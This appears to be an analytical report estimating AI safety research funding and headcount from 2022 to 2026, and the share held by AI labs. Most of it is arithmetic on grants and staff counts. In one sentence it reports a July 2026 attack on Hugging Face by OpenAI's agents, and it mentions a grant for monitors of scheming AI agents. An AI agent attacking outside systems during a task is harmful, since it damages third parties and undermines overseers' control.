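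McAleese counted grants meant to reduce risks from advanced AI and left out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. Several of the funds also support other causes, so he included only part of their giving: $13.2 million of the $19.86 million he found for SFF, and $4 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's $5.4 million. The Future of Life Institute had not yet published its 2024 grants, so he estimated its figure from the programmes it had announced.

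This is close to the narrow definition of safety, but it covers more than research. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants included $6.9 million to Epoch AI and $4 million to the Center for AI Safety for general support, which the recipients can spend on any of their work. The $32 million for the labs covers only their safety teams, so the comparison makes the labs' share of research look somewhat smaller than it is.

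McAleese also counted each grant in full in the year the funder made it. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI a five-year grant of $11 million. McAleese counted all $11 million in 2021 and none in 2024, although the Center presumably spent about $2.2 million of it in each of those years.

Some money passes through two funders and could be counted twice. McAleese excluded Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund for this reason. The National Science Foundation's programme was worth $20 million over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. If that $5 million is in both rows, the 2024 total is too high by a negligible amount, about $2.5 million.

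### What the $111 million leaves out

The table has no row for the UK's AI Security Institute, which had more technical staff than any other organisation on McAleese's 2025 list. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for the institute's predecessor, but did not make clear how many years this would cover. It would be $25 million a year if spread over five years, or $63 million a year if spread over two. We have not seen an annual budget for the institute. McAleese lists it as having 50 FTEs, so the two figures would mean $500,000 or $1.25 million per person. The lower figure seems more plausible unless the institute buys a lot of computing power.

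Most university salaries are missing too. McAleese put the universities' own contribution at about $1 million a year, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million, because he thought foundations already paid for most academic safety groups. Judging by the number of conference papers, $1 million seems too low. The AI Safety Research Tracker found 370 safety papers in 2024, and about two thirds of the papers before 2026 had no known link to a safety organisation or funder, which suggests about 245 unlinked papers in 2024. If each took a year of a doctoral student's time, at $100,000 a year (both our assumptions), together they cost about $25 million.

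Investors' money for start-ups is also missing. McAleese's $32 million already includes Conjecture, but his 2025 list has 63 FTEs at other start-ups. At the $300,000 per person he used for Conjecture, they would cost about $19 million a year (our arithmetic).

The largest omission may be in the Open Philanthropy row. The foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which is 2.6 times McAleese's figure. Security work and some of the fieldbuilding may fall outside his definition, but timing probably explains a good part of the gap. The foundation keeps adding back-dated grants to its public database, and some large ones take months to appear, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Anyone who counted the 2024 grants in January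 2025 would have missed any not yet posted. The foundation's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, became public in July 2026 and was still not in the database on 1 November.

SFF's homepage lists $41 million in grants for 2024, also about twice the total McAleese found. If two thirds of that went to AI safety, as in his data, SFF gave $27 million to the field. Using both funders' own totals would raise the 2024 sum from $111 million to about $230 million (our arithmetic).

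### Commitments and spending since 2024

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

A commitment can cover several years of work. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, or about $35 million a year, and Epoch AI $68 million over three, or about $23 million a year. If Coefficient Giving paid out each year's commitments in equal parts over two years, starting in the year it made them, it would spend $676 million in 2026, which is half of the 2025 commitments plus half of the $1 billion. With three-year grants it would spend $506 million (our arithmetic). Actual spending is probably lower still, because money committed partway through a year can't pay for work done earlier that year.

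The other foundations are growing as well. The table below gives Manifund's figures, which are often best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target on a hiring page it has since removed |
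| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The most it plans to give |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Its target; it had raised $60m by August |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communication with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
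| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Mostly extrapolation |
| Total (our arithmetic) | $566m | $1,852m | |

Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here than the $351 million it reports itself because Manifund counted two of Coefficient Giving's funds in full, including work on policy and on other catastrophic risks. Some money also appears in more than one row because the larger funders give to the smaller ones, but Manifund thinks this makes little difference to the overall picture.

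We treat the 2026 total as planned spending. Longview aimed for $200 million, but more recently has said only that it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Manifund has published two 2026 figures for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors: an expected $40 million in its bulletin and an estimated $25 million in its grants database, Trace.

Trace is the widest public record of this money. It covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by 1 November. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels, which may be inaccurate, and that the totals for funders that don't report their donations are guesses. Trace is a good place to look up a particular grant, but we wouldn't use its total to calculate ratios.

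Some of this giving pays for work other than research, as SFF's grants show. SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025. The forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted recipients after a brief look at their websites, put AI's share at 86%, or about $30 million. But Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI, so some of that $30 million pays for campaigning and policy work. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also describes matching pledges, introduced that year, in which a funder promises to match what other people donate to an organisation. These pledges count as spending only if the other donations arrive.

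Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds work closer to pure research. It reports that its AI safety programme awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects in 2025. In 2026 it ran three more calls for proposals, on trustworthy AI, interpretability and multi-agent systems, but had named no winners by November.

### What governments pay

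Governments pay for safety research by employing researchers and by giving grants to outside researchers. The UK AI Security Institute does both. Its Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research, started in July 2025 with £15 million. The fund had grown to £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 people or groups from 42 countries had applied, and the institute had invited 101 of them to submit full proposals.

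At the February 2026 exchange rate, £27 million is about $36 million. If the projects run for two years on average (our assumption), the fund pays out about $18 million a year. The British government shares this cost with other governments, foundations and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million but no figure for Microsoft's. The partners who joined in February contributed £12 million in total, so Microsoft can't have given more than £6.4 million.

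The US National Science Foundation now runs AI Forge with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund university work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Each award is about $1.5 million for one year. The number of awards isn't public yet, but ten would cost about $15 million, 50% more than the $10 million in McAleese's 2024 table.

These sums are all small compared with $1 billion from one foundation. But in 2024, $63 million for the UK institute would have equalled all the funding McAleese found from Open Philanthropy.

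### What the labs pay for outside their walls

Most of the grant programmes that carry a lab's name contain other people's money as well.

| Programme | Size | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10m | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt |
| AI Safety Fund | over $10m since 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors |
| Alignment Project | £27m | Governments, foundations and companies; £5.6m from OpenAI |
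| Call on multi-agent safety | up to $10m | Google DeepMind, Google.org, Schmidt Sciences and two others |
| AI resilience grants | over $130m in preparation in June 2026 | OpenAI Foundation |

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. OpenAI launched the programme in December 2023 "in partnership with Eric Schmidt" and did not say how the two divided the cost. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* says, without giving a source, that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations. Half would be a natural split between two partners.

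The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* names the four philanthropic donors (Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations) but doesn't give amounts. Among other work, the fund paid for Apollo Research's monitors for scheming AI agents and SecureBio's tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. Apollo and SecureBio were among 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. As of November 2026, the fund had named no new recipients that year, and Manifund thinks it is winding down.

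OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is the clearest case of company money paying for outside research. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant doesn't influence which projects the fund selects, but the money still counts toward the share of outside spending that labs pay for. Anthropic had backed the project from the start, but the amount it gave isn't public.

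#### Fellowships, credits and evaluations

When a lab funds a fellow who stays at a university, it is helping to pay for outside research. A fellow who spends six months in a lab's own office, like some of the people Glass.ai counted, does lab research, and the cost belongs in the lab's budget. OpenAI's Superalignment Fellowship gave graduate students $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Fifty university fellows at that rate would cost $7.5 million, so a large fellowship programme can matter as much as a grant fund.

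Free use of a lab's models is harder to value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab gives a university credits worth $1 million at customer prices, and that running the models costs the lab $400,000. The lab gives up only $400,000, unless the university would otherwise have paid for the service. We would count $400,000, because the estimates of the labs' internal spending also use what computing costs them. Announcements tend to use the higher figure. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year over five years, and probably less if we count what the chips cost Nvidia to provide.

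Paid evaluations don't appear in grant records, because a lab that hires an outside firm to test a model is buying a service. We know of no public list of these contracts. If the labs had bought $10 million of outside testing in 2024, enough for 25 people at $400,000 each, we would need to add $10 million to both the field's total and the amount the labs paid. By our arithmetic, the share of work done inside the labs would fall from 22% to 21%, and the share the labs paid for would rise from 31% to 36%.

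Work on a lab's models can also cost the lab nothing. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Coefficient Giving cites this among its reasons for wanting to expand Redwood. If Redwood paid for his time out of its grants, a foundation paid part of the cost of investigating OpenAI's accident.

In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning an AI safety standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Membership fees would be company money, but writing standards is mostly not research, so the body would affect the labs' share of outside research spending only if it commissioned tests or studies.

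#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has promised $25 billion for health research and AI resilience (helping society withstand the harms of AI). That is far more than anything the labs have given directly, but the promise has no annual budget.

Most of the money the OpenAI Foundation has paid out so far went to things other than safety research. Euronews' *OpenAI awards millions to nonprofits under new foundation structure* (2025) reported a first round of $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to more than 200 community nonprofits. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports another $9.5 million to complete that programme and a further $50 million promised for 2026. We count none of this as safety research.

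In June 2026 the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, but it had not published a list of recipients by 1 November. Manifund expects AI resilience grants to total $250 million for the year. They cover biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. If the $250 million were split equally among these four areas, about $63 million would go to model safety.

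We treat this as foundation money because the Foundation is a separate organisation and its grants don't come out of OpenAI's revenue. There is also a reasonable case for counting it as lab money, because the Foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI stock and an OpenAI cofounder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its AI resilience team. We counted Alphabet and Google DeepMind as one payer earlier, and anyone who considers the Foundation just as close to OpenAI would count its grants as lab spending.

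### The two shares in money

With McAleese's figures, the performed share is

32 / (32 + 111.2) = 22%

The $9.9 million of Superalignment Fast Grants and the $3 million from the AI Safety Fund paid for outside research, so they stay in the total but move to the labs' side for the paid share:

(32 + 12.9) / (32 + 111.2) = 31%

The 31% counts all of the money in these two programmes as the labs', so it may overstate the paid share. If Schmidt paid half of the Fast Grants and half of the AI Safety Fund came from philanthropists or Microsoft, the paid share would be 27%. Moving Conjecture's cost from the $32 million to the outside total would lower both shares by about two percentage points (our arithmetic).

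The figures also cover different years, since the $32 million is for 2023 and the grants are from 2024. Lab safety teams were growing in between, so the labs presumably spent more than $32 million in 2024, even without counting their computing.

The next table keeps the labs' $32 million and $12.9 million fixed and adds what McAleese left out. His total already includes the National Science Foundation's $10 million.

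| Outside spending in 2024 | Total outside | Performed share | Paid share, upper figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's grants | $111m | 22% | 31% |
| With the UK institute at $25m | $136m | 19% | 27% |
| With the UK institute at $63m | $174m | 16% | 22% |
| With the UK institute at $63m and universities at $25m | $199m | 14% | 19% |
| Funders' own totals for Open Philanthropy and SFF | $230m | 12% | 17% |
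| Funders' own totals, the UK institute at $63m and universities at $25m | $317m | 9% | 13% |

Adding government money alone lowers the performed share to between 16% and 19%. Applying all the corrections lowers it to 9%, but that compares a fairly complete total for outside spending with a lab figure that McAleese himself thought was too low. If the labs spent three times his estimate, or $96 million, the performed share in the last row would be 23%. So 22% could be about right for 2024, but only because the errors in the lab and outside figures happen to cancel.

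All the amounts are larger for 2026, and the labs' spending is the least certain. We estimated it at roughly $375 million to $1.5 billion a year. To estimate spending outside the labs, we started with the $1,852 million in planned grants and subtracted $324 million to spread Coefficient Giving's commitments over two years. Adding $80 million for the UK institute and the Alignment Project brought the total to about $1.6 billion. We allowed $20 million for grants from the companies, which covers OpenAI's $7.5 million and leaves $12.5 million for any from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

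| 2026 (our arithmetic) | If the labs spend $375m | If the labs spend $1.5bn |
|---|---|---|
| Performed share | 19% | 48% |
| Paid share, company grants only | 20% | 49% |
| Paid share, with the OpenAI Foundation as lab money | 33% | 57% |

We think the share of safety research done inside the labs is more likely to be in the upper half of this range than the lower. The outside total includes a good deal of campaigning, training and policy work, and funders may not give everything they plan to. The labs' total also leaves out the cost of computing for safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

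The labs' direct grants raised the share of spending the labs pay for by up to nine percentage points in 2024, but raise it by only about one in 2026, because foundations have expanded much faster than the companies' grant programmes. Counting the OpenAI Foundation as part of OpenAI now has a much larger effect. At the low end of the range, it raises the share from 20% to 33%, or to about 25% if only a quarter of the foundation's AI resilience money goes to model safety and we leave the rest out of the field's total.

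## How has the labs' share changed since 2022?

The labs employed about 20% of technical safety researchers in September 2022 and 15% three years later, according to our arithmetic from McAleese's two headcounts. The fall may be real, but it is smaller than the errors in the two counts, and a different figure for Google DeepMind alone would remove it. The labs' share of spending has probably risen.

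### The 2022 count

McAleese (2022) counted 277 technical and 86 non-technical FTEs in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, and rounded these to 300 and 100. The table compares his technical figures with those in the corrected edition of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

| | 2022 | His range for 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | 30 |
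| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | 40 |
| Meta | not listed | | 5 |
| All labs | 55 | | 90 |
| Everyone else | 222 | | 514 |
| Labs' share (our arithmetic) | 19.9% | | 14.9% |

The labs grew by about 18% a year and everyone else by about 32%. But the ranges for 2022 are so wide that the labs' share that year could have been anywhere from 6%, if all three labs were at the bottom of their ranges, to 40%, if all three were at the top.

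McAleese also counted lab staff differently in the two years. In 2022 he counted the different authors on DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety publications, which can include people who work on safety only part time. In 2025 he looked for teams that worked on safety full time. If half of the 40 people at those two labs in 2022 worked on safety half time, all the labs combined would have had 45 FTEs and a share of 17%.

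The largest row in 2022 was "Other", which covered 80 independent researchers, trainees, and students working on safety outside the listed organisations. The 2025 list has no such row, so the labs' 2025 share looks too high by comparison. Leaving the row out of the 2022 count would raise the labs' share that year to 28%. Alternatively, adding 80 people to the 2025 count would lower the 2025 share to 13%.

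The labs' share of non-technical FTEs fell from 23% to 4% (our arithmetic), but we put little weight on that because the 2022 list was mostly research groups and the 2025 list adds regulators and campaigners. OpenAI and DeepMind have 10 FTEs each in both years.

### Why the curve of past years doesn't help

The 2025 post also includes a graph of technical FTEs for every year since 2010. It can't be used to track the labs' share, because McAleese assumed that each organisation had its current number of staff from the day it opened.

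Here is the share that his data would give.

| Year | Labs | Whole field | Labs' share (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| 2016 | 45 | 108 | 42% |
| 2022 | 85 | 386 | 22% |
| 2025 | 90 | 604 | 15% |

The method would produce a long, steady decline like this one almost regardless of what happened. The three main labs are older than most of the organisations on the list, and the method treats their size as fixed after their first year, so each new group outside the labs lowers their share.

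McAleese's data for the early years look far too high against an older estimate. They put 45 technical safety staff at DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that DeepMind had 3 to 4 FTEs at the end of that year, and that OpenAI and Google Brain probably had 0.5 to 1.5.

If we use McAleese's older assumption that each organisation grew steadily from one person, the labs' share in 2022 would be about 29% (our arithmetic). But the start-up Conjecture would then have had one person that year, and he counted 10 at the time. Neither method can replace a count made in the year itself, so we have data points only for 2022 and 2025.

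### How far the comparison holds

The 2022 list had 21 technical organisations and the 2025 list has 67. Some of the additions are new since 2022, while others already existed but McAleese either missed them or counted some of their people in the "Other" row. We therefore sorted the 604 FTEs of 2025 by whether their organisation was on the 2022 list, existed then but wasn't listed, or didn't exist yet.

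| Organisations | Labs | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Named on the 2022 list | 85 | 138 |
| Founded by 2022 but not named on that list | 0 | 143 |
| Founded in 2023 or later | 5 | 233 |

The outside organisations named in 2022 had about 140 FTEs in both years, while the labs grew from 55 to 85. The labs' share among the organisations on that first list therefore rose from 28% to 38% (our arithmetic). This comparison favours the labs because it keeps outside groups that have since closed and leaves out any that replaced them.

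The 143 FTEs in the second row are the main problem for the headline comparison. They include 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, founded in 2018, and 18 at Constellation, founded in 2021. If all the organisations in that row had already been at their present size in 2022, and none of their people were in the "Other" row, the labs' true share that year would have been 13%, lower than in 2025. If they had been half their present size, it would have been 16%. We prefer the 16% estimate because most of them were probably smaller in 2022.

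The remaining 233 FTEs are at outside organisations founded since 2023. They are real growth, and they outnumber the 222 that McAleese counted outside the labs in 2022.

### What happened inside the labs

#### Google DeepMind

McAleese's count of 20 people at Google DeepMind in 2022 fits well with the company's own figures. *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind* gives the size and growth rates of the company's main team for severe risks. From these, we calculate that the team had between 16 and 26 people at the end of 2022.

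His figure of 30 for 2025 is probably too low. If it were 69, the top of the range that the team's earlier growth suggests, the labs' share that year would be 20%, the same as in 2022.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic accounts for 25 of the 35 FTEs that the labs added between the two counts. Its later growth is harder to interpret because much of it was in safeguards, the work of stopping people from misusing its models. After the company activated stricter protections called ASL-3, it advertised several such jobs in *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. Applicants needed a strong background in machine learning but no safety experience. Such hiring adds people to the labs without taking any from outside groups, though much of the work is safety only in the wide sense.

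In April 2026 Anthropic also began temporarily reassigning staff. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a company-wide push to strengthen its defences, in which about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the figure of 150 until the end of August.

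Those 150 engineers outnumbered the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at Anthropic in March. A wide count could have reached 269 people in May and might have been back near 119 in August, with hardly any change in the amount of safety research. If the engineers left their usual work for three months (our assumption), they amount to about 38 FTEs over the year. None of them belongs in a narrow count, and keeping a service running reliably is arguably not safety work even in the wide sense.

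#### OpenAI

Of the three labs, only OpenAI has fewer safety researchers on McAleese's second list than on his first. Its number peaked between the two lists, so neither list shows the peak.

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024). A commenter on McAleese's 2022 post wrote that Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said it had about 20 people. The commenter guessed that an earlier team doing similar work had 5 to 10.

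OpenAI's long-term safety team lasted less than a year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts. The company said this change had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

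The resignations, rather than the dissolution of the team itself, reduced the number of researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who said nearly half had left, told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and about 16 remained in August 2024. These are one person's recollections, and he had left the company in April, but 16 is close to the 15 FTEs McAleese counted a year later. Kokotajlo also said some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

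(The proportion has grown in the retelling. Fourteen out of 30 is 47%. By October 2024 Fortune (2024) was calling it "around half", and Obsolete's *End of an Era* made it more than half.)

Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 about a year later, according to Obsolete. If Kokotajlo's numbers are right, the share of employees working on long-term safety fell from about 4% to about 1% (our arithmetic). But only the loss of the 14 people affects OpenAI's share of the safety field.

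Even the loss of 14 people overstates the effect on the labs' share, because some of them went to another lab. Leike and John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who briefly took over its work on long-term risks, both joined Anthropic. The labs' share of a field of 604 people would have fallen by 2.3 percentage points if all 14 had moved to nonprofits or universities, and not at all if they had all gone to Anthropic. People also move from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI's new head of preparedness, who is responsible for planning for the risks of its models, came from a safety team at Anthropic, according to Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*.

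Sutskever founded his own company, which is not on McAleese's list.

OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In July 2026 it put its safety and research teams under one leader, and its head of safety systems left, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but the company denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, found that both accounts describe the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for one area, such as biology or cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost their job in the change.

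These changes may well affect how much influence safety staff have, but they are a poor guide to how many there are, and they make the staff harder to count. If OpenAI spread 15 full-time safety researchers across 15 other teams, a count based on dedicated teams would include none of them, even if they all kept doing the same work.

Another reason news coverage of individual departures is misleading is that newly hired safety researchers rarely make the news. Scripps News covered the resignations of the head of Anthropic's safeguards research and a researcher at OpenAI, who left within days of each other in February 2026. Anyone following the field through the press would probably conclude that the labs' safety teams were shrinking, even at Anthropic, where McAleese's figure nearly tripled.

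### What happened outside

McAleese posted his first count on 28 September 2022. He expected the field to keep growing, partly because funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, had been rising. About six weeks later, the FTX Future Fund closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The fund had used money from the exchange's founders to support AI safety and other causes.

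We have not seen a count of the safety researchers who lost funding when it closed. Outside groups presumably hired more slowly for a while, just before OpenAI set up its Superalignment team. The labs' share could therefore have been above 20% for part of 2023 or early 2024, but nobody made a comparable count in those years.

Governments started hiring in 2023. The 2022 lists had no government institutes. By 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had 50 technical FTEs and another 25 in governance, the European AI Office had 50, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had 10. Including one person at ARIA, a British research funding agency, McAleese's two 2025 lists count 136 government FTEs.

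Most of the people at the European AI Office are there to apply the EU's AI law, so technical staff are the better comparison. The UK institute built up a technical staff of 50 in two years, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together added 30 in three years. Without the 51 technical FTEs at government bodies, the labs' share in 2025 would be 16.3% instead of 14.9%. By our arithmetic, these government staff account for a little over a quarter of the apparent fall since 2022.

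New nonprofits and start-ups account for more of it. Excluding government bodies, organisations outside the labs founded since 2023 had 182 technical FTEs, including 31 at METR, 29 at Goodfire, 19 at Apollo Research and 15 at Transluce. But the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the technical side of MIRI and a research group at New York University, which together had 28 FTEs in 2022, all ended in 2024. MIRI now appears on the non-technical list, with five people working on advocacy.

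The two lists are least reliable for universities. They show the Center for Human-Compatible AI shrinking from 25 FTEs in 2022 to 10 in 2025, but one of its researchers put the 2025 figure at 18. The lists also miss people who have taken up safety research without joining a safety group. There seem to be many more of these people than there used to be, since the share of conference safety papers with a known link to the organised field fell by more than half in 2026.

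### Did the share rise or fall?

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, both lists as published | 20% (2022) | 15% (2025) |
| Technical FTEs, organisations named in 2022 only | 28% (2022) | 38% (2025) |
| Technical FTEs, with missed older groups at half their size in 2022 and Google DeepMind at 69 in 2025 | 16% (2022) | 20% (2025) |
| Safety papers linked to any tracked organisation or funder | 34% (2019–2025) | 16% (2026) |
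| Spending on work done inside the labs | 22% (2024) | 19–48% (2026) |

We calculated all these percentages ourselves. The published lists and the papers suggest that the field outside the labs grew faster than the labs did. The papers are only indirect evidence, because the 16% is an upper limit on the labs' share in 2026, not an estimate of it. The other headcounts and the funding figures suggest that the labs' share rose as their budgets and teams grew.

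In 2016, several researchers left nonprofits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimated that a researcher who moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much, so spending would rise without the field gaining any people.

Higher pay at the labs also raises their share of spending, even if nobody moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 lab researchers cost $600,000 each and 40 outside researchers cost $150,000 each. The labs have 20% of the people and 50% of the spending. If the cost of a lab researcher then rises to $2 million, the labs' share of spending goes up to 77% with no change in headcount.

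The two spending estimates also cover different things. The lab figure behind the 22% is McAleese's $32 million, which includes very little for computing, while the 2026 estimate includes all of Anthropic's computing. If we count only the cost of staff at the labs, the 2026 share is between 3% and 32%, so it could have risen or fallen. We still think a rise is more likely, because computing is now such a large part of labs' safety spending, but we can't tell how large it would be.

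The evidence on headcount is close to balanced. Correcting the lists for older groups that McAleese missed in 2022, and for growth at Google DeepMind, turns the apparent fall in the labs' share into a rise. However, neither correction covers university researchers outside safety groups, whose number seems to have grown fastest, judging by the papers. We lean slightly towards a small fall in the labs' share of narrow safety researchers between 2022 and 2025, but we would not be surprised if a better count showed the opposite.

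Since September 2025, both sides have had far more money to hire with, and nobody has repeated the count of the whole field.

### Counting the same way twice

A list made in 2027 with McAleese's method would have the same problem as the 2025 list. It would include organisations he had missed, so readers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from hiring and how much from better searching.

Many LinkedIn profiles give the months when someone started and left each job, so a firm like Glass.ai could get around this by counting the people working on safety in September 2022 and now in a single search, with the same definition and search terms. The search would miss some people who have since left the field and deleted or rewritten their profiles, so its 2022 figure would be somewhat low. But this should affect the labs and everyone else in roughly similar ways, so the labs' share should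 be less distorted than the totals.

The count would have to include:

- groups that have closed since 2022, and older groups that earlier lists missed, at the size they had on each date
- lab researchers wherever they sit in the company, since the teams keep changing
- independent researchers and trainees, in both years or in neither
- university researchers outside the safety groups, perhaps found through the authors of safety papers in each year
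- an estimate of how much of their time people spend on safety, made in the same way inside and outside the labs
- staff on temporary assignments, such as Anthropic's 150 engineers, only for the months they worked on safety

It would also need a rule for people who work at a lab but are employed elsewhere. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. The four groups had 94 FTEs on McAleese's 2025 list, slightly more than all the labs combined. If 10 of those people worked at OpenAI full time, crediting them to OpenAI would raise the labs' share from 14.9% to 16.6% (our arithmetic). We would credit them to their own employers, who decide what they work on after the assessment ends.

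## How much safety research depends on the labs' income, and which kinds?

If the labs cut their safety staff by 30%, the field would lose about 4% of its researchers by McAleese's count, or about 12% by Glass.ai's larger count of lab staff (our arithmetic). The labs fund very little outside research, though much of it needs their models. They have better reasons to protect testing and safeguards than long-term research, so a fall in income would probably cut long-term research much more than these averages suggest.

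### Three degrees of dependence

Safety research by the labs' own staff depends most directly on the labs' income. This research employs somewhere between 90 people (McAleese's list) and 373 (Glass.ai's count), and we estimated that it costs $375 million to $1.5 billion a year.

Outside research funded by lab grants is a much smaller category. We assumed the companies would give $20 million in grants in 2026, a little over 1% of the $1.6 billion that we expect funders outside the labs to spend. If every lab stopped giving, most outside groups would lose little or no funding. A few programmes would lose more, such as the UK's Alignment Project, which got about a fifth of its £27 million from OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation's grants depend more on the value of its OpenAI stock than on the company's income.

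Some outside groups also sell services to labs, such as model testing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns in *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* that labs might prefer evaluators who set easier tests. A group that relies on these fees would therefore depend on both the labs' income and their approval.

The third kind of dependence is on a lab's models, free credits or co-authors. Researchers who study how Claude behaves, for example, need access to Claude. But a lab that is short of money has good reason to keep selling access, so a university team would probably lose its free credits long before it lost access to the model. Projects that need unreleased models are more at risk, because labs don't sell access to those.

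Interpretability research doesn't depend entirely on the labs' income, because academics can do it with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The work requires looking inside a model, which customers can't do with Claude or ChatGPT, but the IAPS team points out that it doesn't require the largest models.

We calculate from the AI Safety Research Tracker's counts that Google DeepMind's staff co-authored 65 conference papers that someone else presumably led. Most of these papers would probably still exist without the DeepMind co-authors, perhaps in a weaker form. We haven't seen a count of how much outside research depends on the labs in this third way. We wouldn't add such a count to the other two, since much of that research needs only a product that anyone can buy.

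### How secure is the labs' money?

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on customers and investors, but OpenAI needs investors far more. We treat Anthropic's figures as confirmed because they come from its stock market filing, and OpenAI's as only reported because they come from leaked documents and unnamed sources.

| 2026 | Anthropic (confirmed) | OpenAI (reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2bn, January to September | $36bn expected for the year |
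| Cash flow | +$3.9bn, first half | −$45bn expected for the year |
| Cash and investments | $131bn before its listing | over $73bn after the first quarter |
| Operating costs covered by customers (our arithmetic) | 96%, first half | 38%, first quarter |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* attributes OpenAI's expected revenue to a presentation that the Financial Times saw. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives a higher figure, $50 billion, which a source gave to Reuters in October. The higher figure is an annualised rate (what OpenAI would earn in a year at its recent pace), so the two are compatible for a company that started the year much smaller.

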